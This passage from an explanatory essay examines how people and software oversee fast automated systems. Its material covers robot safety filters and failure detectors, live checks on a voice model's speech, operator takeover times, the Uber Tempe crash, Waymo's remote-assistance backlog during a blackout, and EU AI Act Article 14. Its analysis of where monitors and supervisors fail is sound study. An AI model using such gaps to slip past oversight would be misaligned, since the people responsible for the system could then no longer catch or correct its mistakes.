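If the person has also been walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the true distance is 0.36 metres, already below the minimum. Even with a fresh reading of 0.8 metres, the cap should be 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 metres a second, so the robot should back away. A filter that treats the person as stationary would let the robot keep advancing.

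### Filters on robots that follow instructions

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a safety filter, called a control barrier function, to π0.5 without retraining it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names an object for the robot to avoid, such as a glass beside the dish it has to pick up. Other software locates the object and encloses it in an imaginary ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter adjusts each command to keep them away from the object. The calculation nearly always takes 2.2 milliseconds or less. A tracker updates the object's position every 250 milliseconds.

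In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use signals inside the VLA to identify the object it is reaching for, and treat everything else as an obstacle. They update the obstacles' positions at every control step. For comparison, they test a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start but no updates.

Both tests used π0.5 on simulated robot arms. The table shows Agarwal's results averaged over six conditions, one of which had a stationary object, and Park and colleagues' results averaged over four sets of tasks with moving obstacles.

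| Test | Filter | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | None | 66% | 63% |
| Agarwal | Position updated every 250 ms | 27% | 61% |
| Park and colleagues | None | 76% | 69% |
| Park and colleagues | Position fixed at the start | 71% | 64% |
| Park and colleagues | Position updated every 50 ms | 27% | 69% |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Agarwal counted a collision if the object moved by more than 1 millimetre, while Park and colleagues counted any contact with an obstacle. But in Park and colleagues' test, a filter using an old position was hardly better than no filter.

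On average, the filters also had little effect on the share of tasks completed. But when Agarwal tested stationary objects, the share of attempts in which the robot avoided the object but failed its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 22% with one. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the unfiltered robot avoided the object in only 17% of attempts. In a small test on a physical arm, the filter reduced the number of attempts in which the robot touched the object from 11 of 16 to 3, but the robot completed 11 tasks instead of 13.

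Updating the positions takes time and can introduce errors. Even on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards, Park and colleagues' full filter took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step, mostly to process a new image. On one set of long tasks with a stationary obstacle, the robot collided in 39.5% of attempts with this filter, compared with 14% with the filter that had the exact starting position. Their filter also protects only the end of the arm, so the forearm can still knock over a glass.

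A barrier function's mathematical proof of safety holds only under certain conditions. In Agarwal's system, the proof assumes that the object stays still, that the measurements are exact and that a safe action always exists. If the software can't find a safe action, it carries out the policy's original command unchecked. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead, which is probably better for an arm on a table, though stopping isn't safe for every machine.

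A filter's corrections can also lead the policy to choose worse actions afterwards. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a corrected action can take the robot away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations. In Agarwal's system, the policy also can't account for a correction until it produces its next action chunk. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) therefore filters a whole chunk at once, so that the arm can go around a bottle and still complete the task.

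### Is a failure alarm worth acting on?

A robot can keep a safe distance from everyone and still put the wrong cup in the dishwasher. To catch such mistakes, researchers build failure detectors, which calculate a score during the task and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates a detector by its false-alarm rate (the share of successful attempts that trigger an alarm) and by how long it takes to detect a failure. A lower threshold triggers the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. In *FailureSpot* (2026), the threshold changes during the task because scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

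*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks which objects most influence a VLA's actions. If the instruction is to put a bowl on a plate, those objects should mostly be the bowl and the plate. The detector compares this pattern with one from a successful attempt, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ too much for three seconds.

The researchers needed only successful attempts to set the threshold. For each attempt, they calculated how high the threshold would have to be to avoid stopping it. They then sorted these values from lowest to highest and chose one near the top. With 99 successes, they would choose the 95th value, so about 5% of successful attempts would trigger a false alarm.

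In simulations with four VLAs, the detector stopped 87% to 100% of failed attempts and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second attempt. The detector can't stop anything in the first five seconds, because it ignores the first two and then needs three seconds of evidence. The robot took 10 steps a second in these tests, so it had carried out at least 50 commands before the detector could stop it. The detector is fast enough to save time on a hopeless attempt but much too slow to prevent a collision.

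Other detectors respond faster. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a detector that uses signals inside the policy. In one test, it caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, typically 10 control steps after the failure began. But when it used only the first few images from another VLA, LingBot-VLA, it scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5.

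An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot can do something about the failure. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues saved the state of simulated robots at many points during a task, then restarted them from each point to compare responses. One VLA failed 66 times in 481 attempts. In 14 of these failures, the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on from at least one of the saved points. When it could also try a scripted recovery, in which it froze, put down anything it was holding and backed away, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither response offered a good chance of success at any point tested.

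The robot could also stop and start again, but then false alarms become expensive. Stopping a failed attempt early saves some time, while stopping a successful one wastes a reset and a whole new attempt. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{saving from each detected failure}}{\text{cost of each false alarm}}$$

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail, for a detector that catches every failure. If 14% of attempts fail and a false alarm costs five times as much as an early stop saves, *f*\* is 0.14 ÷ 0.86 ÷ 5, or about 3.3%. Using their own costs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a perfect and immediate detector could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. In 15 comparisons with real detectors, ignoring the alarms was always cheaper.

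By that standard, the false-alarm rate of 3% to 5% in Darwish and colleagues' test looks too high, but the break-even rate would be higher for a robot that fails more often. The calculation also counts only time and resets. Failed attempts in these simulations ran out of time, so there was no injury to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar distinction between fighter jets, where a needless manoeuvre can ruin a mission, and lift doors, where reopening needlessly is much better than missing a person in the way. A false-alarm rate that is too high for a robot tidying a table might be acceptable for one carrying a pan of hot oil.

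### Checking speech while someone is listening

A voice model can say something harmful before anyone has read it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes programs that check what the user and the model say during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the model's reply, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

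At 150 words a minute, a check that comes one second late lets the user hear two or three words. Those words do little harm if they only begin a long set of dangerous instructions, but they are enough for an insult or somebody's name. Delaying all speech by a second would let the check finish first, but it would also add a second to the wait before every reply, which is several times the usual gap between speakers.

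OpenAI also tested the model's own replies. One set of tests used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and another used artificial speech based on OpenAI's safety policies. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Topic | Users' recordings: old model | Users' recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Artificial speech: old model | Artificial speech: GPT-Live-1 |
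|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The artificial tests also covered hate, where the score rose from 0.87 to 1.00, and gore, where it rose from 0.61 to 0.97. The drop for emotional reliance in users' recordings wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI says real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and may include repeated attempts to push the model towards unsafe answers. This may explain why GPT-Live-1 did better on emotional reliance with artificial speech.

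These scores don't show how often GPT-Live gives unsafe answers in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. For the tests based on users' recordings, it chose cases that the old models had handled badly, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would on a random sample.

The scores are also weak evidence of how well the checks work during the conversation. OpenAI was scoring the safety of the replies themselves, although *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from deeplearning.ai, treats the scores as rates at which the models flagged disallowed content. OpenAI's testers also tried to provoke unsafe replies with the system-level safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to test the model's training, but OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly the live checks respond, how much they miss or how often they interrupt a harmless conversation.

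### What if nobody can write the condition down?

A filter can enforce only conditions that software can measure. Engineers can easily write a formula for "stay half a metre away from people", but not for "don't frighten the child". Even a simple condition, such as whether anyone is under the car, can be hard to check, as the Cruise crash showed. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can rarely define every safety constraint explicitly.

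Researchers can instead try training a filter on examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that learn from camera images to prevent accidents that are hard to define mathematically, such as spilling the contents of a bag. One of these filters prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag at all. The paper traces part of the problem to training on simple labels of "safe" and "unsafe". With only those labels, the filter can't detect how close an action is to causing a spill until the last moment. The paper proposes a smoother measure of safety, which should make the filter less clumsy, but a proof based on a learned measure still depends on the measure being right.

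Another option is to let a general-purpose model work out what matters and leave enforcement to a formula. Agarwal's vision-language model, for example, names the object to avoid. This usually works, but in 6 of 624 simulated attempts the model's description led the filter to guard the wrong object, even though the filter's calculations were correct.

Defenders of Simplex can also reply that a filter only has to rule out the worst results, not recognise good behaviour, and that many of those results are physical and measurable, such as hitting a wall or a person. This is convincing for a delivery robot, and a filter can apply such a rule at every step. It is much less convincing for a voice model, where the harm depends on what the words mean to the listener, or for a household robot that might put raw chicken on the salad.

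A filter also can't reject an action for a reason its designers never considered, whereas a driver can reject a route because she knows a bridge is closed. A learned detector may flag something unusual, but it needs examples of normal behaviour and usually some time. Engineers can therefore replace human review of a fast robot's actions fairly well when they know the danger and can measure it, but only partly otherwise.

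## Can a person supervise a system that does not wait?

A person can supervise a machine that acts too fast for anyone to approve each action. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a computer runs the control loop while a person sets its goals, monitors it and takes over if something goes wrong. One person can watch a robot for a whole shift but would need 100 days to read all the commands from that shift.

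A machine that needs a person's approval for every action stops if that person falls asleep, but a supervised machine carries on. Supervision therefore helps only if the supervisor notices the problem, works out what to do and acts before anyone gets hurt.

### Why good automation makes poor supervisors

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial plant can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. After the designers have automated whatever they can, the operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

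Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand may manage for a few years, but a successor who has only watched it never learned how. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

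Even a motivated person can't watch a system closely for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. A control loop can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heating pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each day to keep the room at 20 °C, so the supervisor sees a normal temperature until the valve is fully open and the room starts to cool.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training their operators. A robot that fails once an hour gives its supervisor eight chances to practise in a shift, while one that fails once a year gives almost none. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. This could work for a chemical plant or a car, but a person couldn't hold a stretched plasma in place by hand even with practice.

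### How quickly can a driver take over?

The best measurements come from automated driving. Researchers let a car or simulator drive itself, ask the person at the wheel to take over and measure how long they take to do so. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds.

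Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once during the experiment. They were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and its spread rose together, so conditions that slow drivers down make them less predictable.

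These figures probably make supervision look easier than it is. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that they are group averages, that individual drivers can take much longer, and that collisions happen among the slow ones. The analysis also measured how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. People in an experiment may also expect something to happen, unlike a driver on her hundredth uneventful trip.

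*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, finds that alerts cut takeover times by about 65% and head-up displays, which project information in front of the driver, by about 15%. But even in the 2.7 seconds an average driver needs to take over, a robot running at 50 steps a second would complete 135 control steps, and the TCV tokamak's controller would complete 27,000.

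### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

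| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | |
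| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The software had more than five seconds of measurements, but whenever it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

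Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but she got no alert when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually.

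At 44 mph, the car travelled about 20 metres a second. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to respond would have covered 54 metres before braking, and another 22 metres while braking as hard as the road allowed. She would have needed an alert about four seconds before impact to stop in time. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human reaction to prevent the crash. The operator wasn't unusually slow, since she had taken over 3 seconds to respond to a different alert 19 minutes earlier.

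An operator watching the road wouldn't have needed the alert, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The crash therefore doesn't show that the car was impossible to supervise. But the operator behaved much as Bainbridge's argument would predict. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. That evening, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's failure to guard against this kind of complacency as a contributing cause.

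Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, a simple automatic brake would probably have protected the woman better than a supervisor whom the software alerted at the last moment.

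### When the car sends the question

Some companies have people answer questions from a car instead of watching it for signs of trouble. Waymo, which runs robotaxis without drivers, calls this remote assistance. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company says that its agents don't steer the cars or continuously monitor them. When a car sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, an agent looks at the information from the car and answers, usually within seconds. The software can accept or reject the advice.

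The machine now queries the person, who waits for a request, provides information and stops. The machine then decides what to do with the answer. This uses people's time well. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The car still controls its own braking and steering while it waits, and Waymo says most questions no longer need an answer by the time an agent replies.

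But the person can help only with problems that the software detects and that can wait several seconds. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance isn't designed to prevent imminent collisions. In Tempe, the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so asking an agent for help would have been useless.

The remote agent's answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then drove past while the bus's stop signs were still extended. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

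The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that this casts doubt on companies' claims that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The claim is more plausible when the software can check the advice against its sensors, as when an agent suggests a path through a cyclist. If the software has asked about the bus because its own information is ambiguous, it has little reason to reject a confident answer.

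### A thousand cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stayed stopped at intersections and added to the traffic jams.

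A small example shows how this can happen to a service that normally has enough staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, which makes about 17 a minute. Ten agents who need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, so they normally keep up. Then the lights go out and all 1,000 cars send their hourly request within the same five minutes, or 200 a minute. If *λ* requests arrive per minute and the agents can answer *μ*, the backlog after *t* minutes is

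$$B = (\lambda - \mu)\,t = (200 - 20) \times 5 = 900$$

The last car in the queue waits 900 ÷ 20 = 45 minutes. The agents could answer 1,200 requests in an hour, which is enough for the total, but the requests don't arrive evenly. Preventing the backlog would take 100 agents, more than 90 of whom would be idle at any moment on an ordinary day. The real situation can be worse, because a car that gets an answer may drive to the next dark light and send another request.

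Stalled cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

### Two accounts of the power cut

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed some figures in a filing to the commission.

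In the filing, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The filing doesn't include how long the stops lasted. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its rides.

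*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its rides. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records weren't designed to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that staff probably left many incidents unreported.

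Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, since each car followed a cautious rule that works well when only a few cars need help. The mistake was to let hundreds of cars depend on the same group of people during an event that affected every car.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there need less confirmation from agents. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company told the city that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. It wouldn't say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

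The blackout setting solves the backlog mainly by making the cars request help less often. Google had likewise stopped asking its data-centre managers for approval. Waymo may well be right that its cars can cross dark intersections safely without help, but with each request it removes, a person loses a chance to catch a mistake. Outsiders can't easily judge this trade-off, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

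Three reports of later problems at Waymo describe causes other than a backlog of requests. In November 2026, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways after, among other incidents, three of them drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. A week later, it paused its San Francisco service because cars were getting stuck on flooded streets (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

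### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to guard against relying on it too much, disregard, override or reverse its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state.

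The article mostly requires supervision, not approval. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity and water supply. The later date applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

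Whether the article fits a fast control loop depends partly on what counts as the output. A person cannot override a motor command that lasts 20 milliseconds or reverse a collision, but can change a setpoint, reject a planned task or end a run. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for this broader reading of "output", and without it the law would effectively ban many ordinary controllers. Read this way, the article fits the slow decisions around a loop reasonably well, but it provides little protection during the seconds before a supervisor can respond.

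Uber's test car is a useful case for checking Article 14, even though the Act wouldn't have covered it. The operator had three weeks of training and could take control instantly by steering, braking or pressing a knob, so she nominally had most of what Article 14 lists. A regulator could still object that nobody can effectively oversee a car that gives no warning of an emergency for a second and then sounds an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

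To take the word "effectively" seriously, developers would have to measure how long real supervisors take to respond, including the slow and distracted ones. If some need 10 seconds, the machine's automatic safeguards would have to keep people safe for at least that long without a supervisor's help.
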